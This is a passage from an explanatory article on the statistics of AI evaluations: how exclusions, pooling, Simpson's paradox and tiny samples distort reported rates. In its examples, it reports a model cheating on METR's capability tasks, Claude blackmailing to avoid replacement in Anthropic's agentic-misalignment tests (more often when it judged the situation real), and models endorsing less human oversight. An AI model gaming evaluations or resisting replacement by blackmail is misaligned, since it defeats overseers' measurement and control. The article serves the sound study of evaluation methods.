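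It isn't clear whether the models caused these failures. The two DeepSeek models, which Li and Huang reached through DeepSeek's own service, gave no invalid answers, while the other four ran through a mixture of services. That suggests a fault in the connection. But GLM-5.3 had only six invalid answers, even though its recorded services were the same as those for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Li and Huang count invalid answers as wrong in their main result, and warn that leaving them out "conditions on successful completion".

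Retries can act as an exclusion rule. When a question had several responses, the benchmark kept the latest readable one. Kimi-K3's answers to the original 3,000 questions came from 4,159 requests, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's came from 3,002. A model that gets more attempts has more chances to produce a readable answer, and the final score doesn't show how many attempts it had.

### Attempts in which the model cheated

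Cheating is harder to classify than an empty answer, because a cheating attempt can look like a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating in a larger share of the model's attempts than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

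METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, according to R&D World, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which left little data to determine where the curve crosses 50%.

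The 11.3-hour figure describes how long a task the model can complete within the rules when it is free to break them, and the 270-hour figure describes how long a task it can get past the scorer by any means. Neither directly estimates what the model could have done if cheating had been impossible, but they give rough limits, since 11.3 hours assumes that every cheating attempt would otherwise have failed and 270 hours assumes that every one would have succeeded. The 71-hour figure, which leaves out the cheating attempts, lies between them but is not a neutral compromise. If the model cheated mostly when it couldn't solve a task honestly, the remaining attempts make it look too capable.

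The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of that under the usual rule and appears far ahead if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement, rightly, since the treatment of cheating changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The Decoder reports that METR doesn't believe the model is far above the state of the art.

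### Exclusions that depend on the results

Some rules drop questions based on how the tested models did on them. Epstein at first dropped any question that no model answered correctly even when given the relevant rule, because he thought such a question was probably unclear rather than hard. A model's score therefore depended on which other models he had tested. When he added fifteen models to the original ten, some of the new models correctly answered questions he had dropped. Those questions came back into the count as wrong answers for all ten original models.

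For example, a model with 100 correct answers out of 135 scores 74.1%. If two dropped questions return to the count, its score falls to 100 out of 137, or 73.0%, though its answers haven't changed. The scores of the ten original models moved by up to about 1.4 points. Epstein repaired two medical billing questions at the same time, so he can't separate the effects of the two changes. The rule now excludes nothing, because each of the 142 questions has a correct answer from at least one model.

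Li and Huang instead removed questions that were too easy. They cut 508 of the 3,000 Bazi questions, including 477 that all six models had answered correctly. Removing such a question takes one correct answer and one question from every model's count, so all the scores fall. It also widens the gaps between models, because the same difference in correct answers is a larger share of a shorter test. Kimi-K3's lead over the weakest model, MiniMax-M3, grew from 10.4 to 12.4 points even though the researchers reused the original answers. They treat the scores on the shorter list as describing these six models, and they also publish the results for all 3,000 questions.

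Evaluators may also exclude answers for poor quality. Research on *emergent misalignment* examines how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

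Leaving incoherent answers out of the denominator can change both a model's misalignment rate and how it compares with another model. If a model gives 30 misaligned and 50 incoherent answers out of 100, its rate is 30% over all answers and 60% over the coherent ones. A model with 40 misaligned answers and no incoherent ones has a rate of 40% either way, so which model has the higher rate depends on the denominator. Nadaf's main result avoids this problem. Blocking certain patterns of internal activity during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and zero misaligned answers is 0% of any denominator. Average coherence also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the drop didn't come from the model giving more incoherent answers that were then left out of the count.

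The choice of questions can matter just as much. Nadaf cites an earlier study by Betley and colleagues (2025) that found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf therefore never directly compares rates from different sets of questions.

### Subsets that depend on a model's own behaviour

Researchers sometimes restrict a rate to a subset on purpose. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often misleading text makes a model abandon a correct answer. They first gave six open-weight models 959 multiple-choice questions without accompanying text and kept only the questions each model answered correctly, which left between 388 and 512 per model. They then added text that supported a particular wrong answer. On average, the models chose that answer in 29.3% of cases when the text was a true statement about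 the wrong year, place or person, and in 75.4% when it was a false statement about the right one.

The selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two kinds of text, because each model saw both kinds on the same questions, and Wang and colleagues had already chosen those questions based on the model's answers without any text. Comparisons between models are weaker, since each model has its own list of questions. Some questions are probably on a list only because the model guessed correctly. When the researchers took 200 of the questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options, the lists shrank by more than a third. The rate for true but inapplicable text fell from 27.7% to 18.4%, so a conditional rate depends on the selection rule as well as the model.

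Subsets of this kind can become very small. In a separate test, the models judged whether the true but inapplicable text applied to the question. On average, they chose the wrong answer in 66.1% of cases where they had judged that it applied and 20.3% where they had judged that it didn't. But Gemma-3-12B judged the text applicable to only one question, and it got that question wrong. Its resulting 100% rate has a sixth of the weight in the 66.1% average.

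If Gemma-3-12B had judged that text inapplicable too, its rate would have been 0 out of 0. Counting this as 0% would have lowered the average to 49.4%, as though Gemma-3-12B had resisted misleading text that it never faced in this group. Leaving the model out would have given 59.3%, averaged over five models rather than six. Wang and colleagues treat a rate with an empty denominator as undefined, not zero. When they resample the data to calculate confidence intervals, one model's undefined rate makes the average for that resample undefined too, so the set of models never changes unnoticed.

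They also never pool counts across models. Pooling the applicable group would give 74 wrong answers out of 142, or 52%, instead of the equally weighted average of 66.1%. Over a third of those 142 questions come from Qwen3-32B-AWQ, which judged misleading text applicable more often than the other models did. Pooling would therefore weight each model by how often it judged the text applicable. Equal weighting avoids this, but it gives one question from Gemma-3-12B as much influence as 51 from Qwen3-32B-AWQ.

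Wang and colleagues describe the link between judgement and answer as an association, and the same caution applies to a result from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). In that study, models working as agents for simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. According to a passage Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed "far more" in the episodes where its reasoning described the deployment as real.

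Each episode's group depended on what Claude itself stated, not on assignment by the researchers, so this split doesn't show that believing a situation to be real causes blackmail. When Claude reasons closely about the situation, it might both notice signs of a test and find a milder way out. It might also lean towards blackmail first and then describe the situation in a way that fits. Either process could produce the same pattern even if the belief itself had no effect, and a written statement may not reflect whatever drives the model's behaviour.

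MisleadQA's selection is safer in this respect because it comes before the misleading text, whereas Claude's statement comes after the scenario has begun and may share causes with the blackmail. A better way to test for cause would be to randomly assign episodes to prompts with more or fewer signs that the scenario is a test, then compare all the episodes with each prompt, whatever Claude says in them. This would still measure the effect of the prompts, which could influence behaviour in ways other than by changing whether Claude believes it is being tested.

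### Exclude an invalid episode or count it as a failure?

The argument for counting an invalid episode as a failure is strongest when the model caused the problem, for example by returning an empty reply, because the user still has no answer. Counting invalid episodes also keeps the denominator the same for all models and prevents developers from raising a model's score by making it return nothing when it is unsure. The argument for excluding them is that the failure may have nothing to do with the ability being tested. If a server goes down and the episode counts as a failure, the score reflects the server's reliability as well as the model's ability.

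Two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies in Epstein's test had formatting errors because each contained two answers, the second correcting the first. A program that expects a single answer can't use such a reply, but the reply may still contain the right medical rule.

Counting invalid episodes as failures is cautious when measuring a success rate, because it can only lower the score. But if they stay in the denominator of a misbehaviour rate as episodes without misbehaviour, they can only make the model look safer, which is not cautious. An agent that crashed after ten minutes might have deleted a file if it had kept running. If it had already deleted one before the crash, the episode should count as misbehaviour.

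Refusals and other non-answers therefore need their own category. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to use only text that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. When the text was true but inapplicable, this instruction reduced the share of questions on which the models chose the misleading answer from 29.3% to 15.1%, but abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. If the researchers had left out abstentions, the instruction would have appeared to make things worse, because the misled share of answered questions, calculated from the average rates, rose from about 33% to 68%. The instruction required the models to abstain in this case, so they largely did as they were told, but readers can see this only when all the outcomes are reported.

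By default, evaluators should count failures the model caused against its success rate and repeat episodes spoiled by infrastructure faults. The two can be hard to tell apart. Epstein excludes calls that exceed a time limit along with connection faults, but a model may cause its own timeouts by reasoning for too long. Evaluators can check whether another model in the same episode would probably have met the same fault. Repeating an episode until the model gives a valid answer is acceptable only for faults from outside the model, because otherwise the repeats hide the model's own failures.

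As with matching, evaluators should settle these questions before they see any results. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), which tests software agents that control robots, fixes a list of 400 simulated episodes in advance and marks those affected by simulator failures. It computes overall results only after a record confirms that the full set is complete. This rule prevents evaluators from stopping early or dropping an awkward task unnoticed.

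When a fault spoils one model's episode and evaluators can't repeat it, they should also drop the other model's matching episode so that both cover the same scenarios. Epstein does this when he compares each model's answers with and without the relevant rule, and drops the question for that model if either answer is missing. The method works well when faults are rare, but if one model often fails on hard tasks, the remaining pairs will come mostly from easy tasks, and the comparison will be fair only for those. Epstein left out Qwen 3.8 27B entirely because 67 of its 284 replies were empty and any score would have rested on a biased subset of questions.

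Exclusions do less harm when they depend on the scenario rather than on the model. For example, a safety rule about a particular drug can't apply to a patient who isn't taking it. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 30 models on up to 941 decisions and calculated each kind of score only over the decisions eligible for it. They report the number of eligible decisions with the scores, so readers can check whether models had comparable denominators.

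When the choice of rule is disputable, evaluators can compute the rate both ways. Epstein normally leaves out replies that his program can't read. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score by only 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6, so the rule makes little difference for those models. It makes a large difference for Model C, whose rate is 2 of 10 if its six refusals are counted and 2 of 4 if they are left out. A report should give both rates and the number of refusals.

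## How can adding up results reverse a comparison?

Adding up the results of several scenarios before dividing can reverse a comparison, even when evaluators leave nothing out. The invented table from the first section is an example, repeated here with the rates worked out.

| | Scenario X | Scenario Y | Both scenarios added up | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 25% |
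| Model B | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 4 of 15 (27%) | 42% |

*Crude pooling* means adding up the numerators and denominators across groups, then dividing the total numerator by the total denominator. Model A's crude rate of unsanctioned actions was 13 percentage points higher than Model B's. But Model B's rate was about 17 points higher in both scenario X and scenario Y. Averaging each model's two rates with equal weight also puts Model B 17 points higher.

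Model A behaved better than Model B in both scenarios. Its total is higher because most of its episodes were in X, where both models misbehave far more often, and most of Model B's were in Y.

### Why equal totals do not help

Both models had 15 episodes, which makes the crude comparison look fair. The algebra shows why it isn't. Suppose a model has *n*<sub>s</sub> episodes in scenario *s*, with the event in *c*<sub>s</sub> of them, so that its rate there is *r*<sub>s</sub> = *c*<sub>s</sub>/*n*<sub>s</sub>. If *N* is its total number of episodes, then

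crude rate = Σ *c*<sub>s</sub> / *N* = Σ (*n*<sub>s</sub>/*N*) × *r*<sub>s</sub>.

A model's crude rate is the average of its scenario rates, weighted by the share of its episodes that took place in each scenario. Model A's crude rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0%, or 40%. Model B's is 0.2 × 66.7% + 0.8 × 16.7%, or 26.7%. The two models have the same weights only if they have the same share of episodes in each scenario, which an equal *N* doesn't guarantee.

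The difference between two crude rates splits exactly into two parts. Write *w*<sub>As</sub> and *w*<sub>Bs</sub> for the two models' weights in scenario *s*, and *r*<sub>As</sub> and *r*<sub>Bs</sub> for their rates. Then Model B's crude rate minus Model A's is

Σ ½(*w*<sub>As</sub> + *w*<sub>Bs</sub>)(*r*<sub>Bs</sub> − *r*<sub>As</sub>) + Σ ½(*r*<sub>As</sub> + *r*<sub>Bs</sub>)(*w*<sub>Bs</sub> − *w*<sub>As</sub>).

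The first sum, +16.7 points, measures the differences in behaviour within scenarios. The second measures the effect of the difference in mix. Model B's share of episodes in X is 60 points lower than Model A's, and the two models' average rate is 50 points higher in X than in Y (58.3% against 8.3%), so the second sum is −0.6 × 50, or −30 points. The two sums add up to the crude difference of −13.3 points.

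If the imbalance had been milder, with Model A running 10 of its 15 episodes in X and Model B running 5, and each model's rate in each scenario had stayed the same, both crude rates would have been 33%. The order reverses only when the imbalance is larger than that, but any imbalance distorts the size of the gap.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects about fifty years earlier.

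A well-known real case comes from a medical study of two kidney stone treatments, open surgery and a less invasive procedure, with 350 patients each.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Less invasive procedure | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than the other procedure for both small and large stones, but less often overall (78% versus 83%). Doctors tended to use it for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. If both treatments had been used on the mix of stones found among all 700 patients, and had kept their success rates for each size, open surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases and the other procedure in 78%.

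Evaluators can create the same pattern without meaning to. When a model does something alarming in one scenario, they naturally want to run that scenario many more times with that model. The extra episodes improve the estimate for that cell, but they also raise the model's crude rate, even if every other model would have behaved just as badly there.

### When to keep the scenarios apart

Simpson's paper showed that the combined table, rather than the figures for separate groups, sometimes gives the sensible answer. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which to use.

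In the invented table, evaluators decided how many episodes each model would have in each scenario before either model ran. That mix doesn't depend on how the models behave, so evaluators should remove its influence by comparing the models within each scenario.

Now suppose X and Y are two routes through a single scenario. On route X the agent uses an administrator's account, which lets it delete anything, and on route Y it uses a restricted account. Each model had 15 episodes and chose its own route every time. Model A chose the administrator's account in 12 episodes and Model B in 3. The unsanctioned actions are the same as before, so the table is unchanged, but the crude rates of 40% and 27% now correctly measure how often each model misbehaves when given this task. Model A's preference for the administrator's account is part of its behaviour, and a large part of what makes it dangerous.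 Averaging the two routes with equal weight would describe agents that choose each route half the time, which neither model does.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave a condition for splitting the data. To estimate the effect of one thing on another, an analyst should split by variables that block every non-causal connection between the two, and none of these variables may be an effect of the first. The choice of model doesn't affect a scenario mix that the evaluators fixed in advance, but it does affect the route the agent takes. Splitting by route can also mislead, as splitting episodes by Claude's stated beliefs can, because whatever leads a model to choose a route may also make it more likely to misbehave there.

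Some mixes fall between these two cases. For example, evaluators may choose the mix in response to the model by adding episodes wherever it has already misbehaved. Comparing results within each scenario removes the distortion from the uneven weights. But if the evaluators also stopped each series as soon as they saw a failure, the rates within scenarios would tend to be too high as well.

A crude rate can also be a correct forecast and still support a bad decision. Suppose a company uses Model A for work that is 80% like X and Model B for work that is 80% like Y. It should expect incidents in a larger share of Model A's episodes than Model B's. But replacing Model A with Model B on the same work would raise the expected incident rate from 40% to 57%.

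### Putting both models on the same mix

The remedy is a *stratified estimate*, which computes a rate within each scenario and then averages the rates with stated weights. The simplest version gives all *K* scenarios the same weight:

equal-weight rate = (1/*K*) Σ *r*<sub>s</sub>.

Weighting each scenario equally gives 25% for Model A and 42% for Model B. Equal weights make sense when the scenarios are just the ones evaluators chose to write and nobody has a reason to count one more than another. They can be a poor choice if five of the ten scenarios are slight variations on one idea, because that idea then gets half the weight.

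*Standardisation* allows any common mix. If scenario *s* makes up a share π<sub>s</sub> of the target mix, then

standardised rate = Σ π<sub>s</sub> × *r*<sub>s</sub>.

The target might be the mix of tasks in a planned deployment, or the mix in both models' episodes combined. In the invented table, the combined episodes are half X and half Y, so using their mix gives the same result as equal weights. If 90% of the work is like X, the standardised rates are 45% for Model A and 62% for Model B. If 10% is like X, they are 5% and 22%.

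The gap is about 17 points for every mix because Model B's disadvantage is the same in both scenarios. In real results the disadvantage usually varies between scenarios, so the size of the standardised gap depends on the target mix. If a different model leads in each scenario, the mix can also determine which model comes out ahead, and evaluators then have to justify the mix they chose.

The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference estimates the gap directly and gives more weight to scenarios in which both models have many episodes. It takes its name from Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who published a method for combining comparisons across groups of patients in 1959. If the models have *n*<sub>As</sub> and *n*<sub>Bs</sub> episodes in scenario *s*, its weight is

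*w*<sub>s</sub> = *n*<sub>As</sub> × *n*<sub>Bs</sub> / (*n*<sub>As</sub> + *n*<sub>Bs</sub>),

and the estimate is

risk difference = Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>(*r*<sub>Bs</sub> − *r*<sub>As</sub>) / Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>.

The weight is 12 × 3/15 = 2.4 in X and 3 × 12/15 = 2.4 in Y, so the risk difference is (2.4 × 16.7 + 2.4 × 16.7)/4.8 = 16.7 points.

This weight can never exceed the smaller of the two counts. A scenario with 100 episodes of one model and 3 of the other gets a weight of 2.9, while one with 50 of each gets 25. This keeps a scenario with very few episodes of one model from dominating the result, as it could under equal weighting. The drawback is that the weights depend on how the evaluators happened to distribute their episodes. If the gap varies between scenarios, the Mantel-Haenszel figure averages over a mix of scenarios that nobody chose and that may not match any use of the models.

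### Comparing only situations that both groups met

All these methods need a rate for both models in every scenario, and no choice of weights can supply a missing one. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *RT-SAFE* when comparing two conditions. They had eight models each guide a delivery agent along the same 36 routes through a simulated city with pedestrians and traffic, in two modes. In static mode the simulation paused while the model chose its next action, and in real-time mode it kept running.

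One question was whether the models moved more cautiously in real time. They chose the longest available move, 4 metres, 32.7% of the time in static mode and 15.2% of the time in real-time mode. But they were also choosing in different situations. In real time, pedestrians walked into the agent while the model was still computing its move, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per episode. A model that always took short steps in a crowd would take more of them in real time without having changed how it chose.

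Xu and colleagues therefore grouped every choice by how close the nearest person or obstacle had come in the previous step (three ranges, plus a group for missing data) and whether there had been a collision in that step. This made up to eight groups, or strata. For each model and mode, they computed the share of choices in each stratum that were 4-metre moves, then averaged these shares, weighting each stratum by how common it was in both modes combined. They dropped any stratum that occurred in only one mode and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. They report the change from static to real-time mode in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the adjusted change. Three of the eight models show the range of results.

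| | Change before adjustment | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | −41.7 | −22.4 (−26.9 to −17.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | −4.8 | 0.1 (−3.1 to 3.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 | 0.9 (−1.5 to 3.6) |

Comparing similar situations removed nearly half of Grok 4.6's change. The estimates for the two OpenAI models changed sign, but both adjusted intervals include zero, so this isn't a reversal, and the data don't clearly show that either model chose differently in similar situations. GPT-6 Astra's estimate became negative again when the researchers used different boundaries between the distance ranges. The other six models chose fewer 4-metre moves in real time under every set of boundaries tested.

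Restricting a comparison to shared cases has the same drawback here as in APTInvestBench, but the effect was very small because the restriction removed only 21 of about 30,000 choices.

The adjustment also changes what the comparison measures. The situations in this study are partly effects of the mode, since collisions are more common when the world keeps moving while a model decides, and by Pearl's condition an estimate of the mode's full effect shouldn't split results by them. Because the routes were the same in both modes, the unadjusted change measures that full effect on the models' choices. The adjusted change measures only how differently a model chooses after a similar previous step. Even that difference may not reflect the moving world itself, because the instructions for real-time mode included a warning that longer moves increase risk. The strata are also coarse, and Xu and colleagues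 acknowledge that two choices in the same stratum can follow quite different scenes.

Pooling actions across models also changes their results. The share of 4-metre moves fell from 28.4% to 14.1% when all eight models' actions were counted together, and from 32.7% to 15.2% when each model had equal weight. The pooled figures are lower mainly because models that take short steps need more of them, and so contribute more actions to the total. In static mode, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely chose the longest move but made about 64 decisions per episode, compared with 31 for Inkling, so it had about twice as much influence on the pooled share.

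### What a balanced design leaves out

If evaluators run every model the same number of times in each scenario, the scenario weights are the same for all models. The mix part of the difference is zero, and the gap between two crude rates is a weighted average of the gaps within scenarios. An average can't lie outside the range of its inputs, so a model that does worse in every scenario must also do worse in total. A balanced design therefore rules out Simpson's paradox for those scenarios. It is the easiest remedy because it only requires planning.

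The total can still hide important differences. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different written sets of principles and asked whether they would endorse various statements about themselves. They counted the answers that would be worrying from a very powerful system, such as wanting more power or less human oversight. One model was trained on ten articles describing a virtuous agent, and another on a single sentence telling it to be virtuous. Both responded to the same 779 statements, in 13 categories of about 60 each.

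| Category | Ten articles | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to defer to authorities | 43.3% | 18.3% |
| Acting without human oversight at times | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Improving itself | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Standing its ground | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| All 13 categories | 49.7% | 47.4% |

The totals differ by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). In the individual categories, the model trained on ten articles gave more worrying answers in six, the other model gave more in six, and they tied in one. With 13 comparisons, some of this variation is surely noise. But the 25-point gap on deferring to authorities has a p-value of 0.003, which stays below 0.05 even after multiplying by 13. Someone who read only the totals would think the two sets of principles had produced nearly the same model.

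The total can also move in the opposite direction from the result for an important group. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to give less gender-biased answers and tested them before and after on nine types of bias. Half of the test questions contain enough information to answer. The other half don't, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Overall accuracy improved for most types of bias, but all three models became significantly worse on questions about physical appearance that didn't contain enough information. A gain of 20 points on one half of a test and a loss of 10 on the other, for example, average out to a gain of 5. This isn't Simpson's paradox, because the mix of questions was the same before and after training.

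A balanced table can also make a pooled ranking look more certain than it is. In another test, Del Pinal and colleagues placed agents in ten fictional companies. In each, an expert had warned in writing that a plan was illegal or unsafe, and management had overruled the expert and told the agent to approve the plan or help carry it out. Each model went through eight of these scenarios 240 times each and the other two 270 times each, for 2,460 episodes in all. The scenarios' weights are slightly unequal but the same for every model, so adding up the results can't reverse an ordering that holds in every scenario.

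Suppose, though, that one model complied 40 points more often than another in six of ten such scenarios and 40 points less often in the other four. Its pooled rate would be 8 points higher. A test that treats about 2,400 episodes per model as separate evidence would give a p-value far below 0.001, while a test on the ten per-scenario differences would give about 0.56. The tests differ in the same way as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The first covers only these ten scenarios, while the second also covers similar situations, for which each scenario counts as only one observation.

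For this reason, a pooled ranking meant to hold beyond the tested scenarios needs a statistical test based on per-scenario results. Del Pinal and colleagues take this approach in a separate experiment, where a simulated user presses the agent over several turns to give up some power or resource. They average each model's scores within a scenario, subtract one model's average from the other's, and test whether the differences are consistently above or below zero. Because each category has only ten scenarios, they treat the category results as only indicative and rely on the comparison across all fifty.

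### Pooling a relationship

A pooled rate lies between the highest and lowest of the rates behind it, but a pooled correlation can fall outside the range of the correlations behind it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines whether a company can release a change to an AI product based on an evaluation, without first running an A/B test (an experiment that gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users). That is safe only if changes that improve the evaluation score also tend to improve the outcome for users. The relevant measure is *R*², which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in user outcomes across changes that a straight-line prediction from the evaluation results would explain.

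In one simulation, Schultzberg created two classes of change, meant to resemble small prompt edits and full model replacements. The evaluation was a good guide for the first class, with an *R*² of 0.72, but nearly useless for the second, with an *R*² of 0.02. Pooling the two classes gave an *R*² of 0.27, which isn't accurate for either class.

The pooled figure would lead to bad decisions about the second class. Schultzberg applied a release rule fitted to the pooled data. At most 5% of the changes it released without a test should have been harmful or useless, but in the second class the share was 10.6%. A rule fitted to that class alone would have sent every change to an A/B test.

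Pooling can also create a relationship where none exists. Suppose two classes are equally common, and within each, evaluation effects and user effects each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so *R*² is 0. Both kinds of effect average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. In the pooled data, the distance between the classes adds 9 to each variance, making it 10, and creates a covariance of 9. The pooled *R*² is 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. Evaluation effects can indicate which class a change belongs to, but they don't help in choosing between two changes of the same class. Schultzberg calls this "a Simpson-type failure" and advises companies to define their classes before they estimate anything and never to pool across them.

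This advice is hard to follow when data are scarce. Schultzberg also analysed 183 real headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. The pooled *R*² was 0.023. Splitting the experiments into ten classes left 9 to 27 in each, too few to show whether the ratings predicted clicks in any class.

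The invented table has the same problem on a smaller scale. Comparing the models within each scenario removes the distortion from the uneven mix, but the result then depends heavily on two cells of three episodes each. If one of Model B's three episodes in X had ended differently, its rate there would have been 33%, below Model A's 50%, and the equal-weight rates would have tied at 25%. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.70 for the difference between the totals and 0.62 for the comparison within scenarios. Cells of three episodes are too small to establish either ordering.

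## What can two or three episodes show?

The observed rate in a cell of three episodes can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, whatever the underlying probability is. If a model takes an unsanctioned action 10% of the time, about 73% of three-episode cells will have an observed rate of 0%, and about 24% will have a rate of 33%.

### Intervals for every possible result

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for every result of two or three episodes, by three methods.

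| Events | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 to 66% | 0 to 84% | 0 to 0% |
| 1 of 2 | 9 to 91% | 1 to 99% | −19 to 119% |
| 2 of 2 | 34 to 100% | 16 to 100% | 100 to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 56% | 0 to 71% | 0 to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 6 to 79% | 1 to 91% | −20 to 87% |
| 2 of 3 | 21 to 94% | 9 to 99% | 13 to 120% |
| 3 of 3 | 44 to 100% | 29 to 100% | 100 to 100% |

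The normal approximation is the usual textbook method. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve (the normal distribution) more and more closely as their number grows. For an observed rate *p̂* over *n* episodes, the interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The square root is the *standard error*, which measures how far observed rates typically fall from the true rate. The formula estimates it from the observed rate, and this estimate fails badly in small cells. When *p̂* is 0 or 1, the estimated standard error is zero, so three episodes without the event would seem to prove that it never happens.

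In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson avoided this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead. A candidate *p* belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, that is, if

(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96.

Solving for *p* gives the Wilson interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

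For 0 of 3, the condition reduces to *p* ≤ 1.28(1 − *p*), so the upper limit is 1.28/2.28, or 56%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a rate only if the probability of the observed count, or a more extreme one, would be below 2.5% at that rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no events in three episodes is (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 2.5% at *p* = 71%, so the interval's upper limit is 71%. This method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true rate, whatever that rate is, and its intervals are wider as a result.

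Wilson's method has no such guarantee. If a model's true rate is 6%, 17% of cells of three will contain at least one event. The Wilson interval for each of those cells starts above 6% and misses the true rate, so coverage is 83%. A model with a true rate of 60% would show no event in three episodes 6.4% of the time, but the Wilson interval for 0 of 3 ends at 56%. The exact interval is better for someone who needs a dependable upper limit on a harmful behaviour, while Wilson's is a better general description of a cell.

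Neither method helps much with the invented table. In scenario Y, the Wilson interval is 0 to 56% for Model A's 0 of 3 and 5 to 45% for Model B's 2 of 12, so Model A's interval contains all of Model B's.

### How the methods perform in simulations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often each kind of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 success probabilities at random between 0 and 1. For each probability, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the probability that had generated the data.

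The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time at every sample size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did poorly. Resampling three identical outcomes can only produce the same three outcomes, so these intervals also have zero width when the event occurs in all of the observed episodes or none of them.

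If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation, the four possible results of three episodes are equally likely. Half of all cells therefore have a result of 0 of 3 or 3 of 3, and their normal intervals have zero width and miss the true rate. The intervals for 1 of 3 and 2 of 3 nearly always contain the true rate because they are so wide. Overall coverage is therefore about 50%, compared with 96% for Wilson's method.

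Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sizes. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, which is an assumption made before the test about how plausible each rate is. Bowyer and colleagues treated all rates as equally likely. For 0 of 3, their Bayesian interval is 1 to 60%, close to the Wilson interval. They recommend either method for a single rate and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals needlessly wide. They base this mainly on coverage averaged over many true rates, which can hide poor coverage at a particular rate, such as the 83% above.

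The failures also occur with real results. On a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found normal-approximation intervals that extended past 100% and others that shrank to a single point.

Miller recommends the normal approximation, with an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average score. He restricts it to evaluations with "a large number of questions" but gives no minimum. The tests in his examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for thousands of items and warn against it below a few hundred, but they don't say at what size it becomes safe, since that depends on the data. The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

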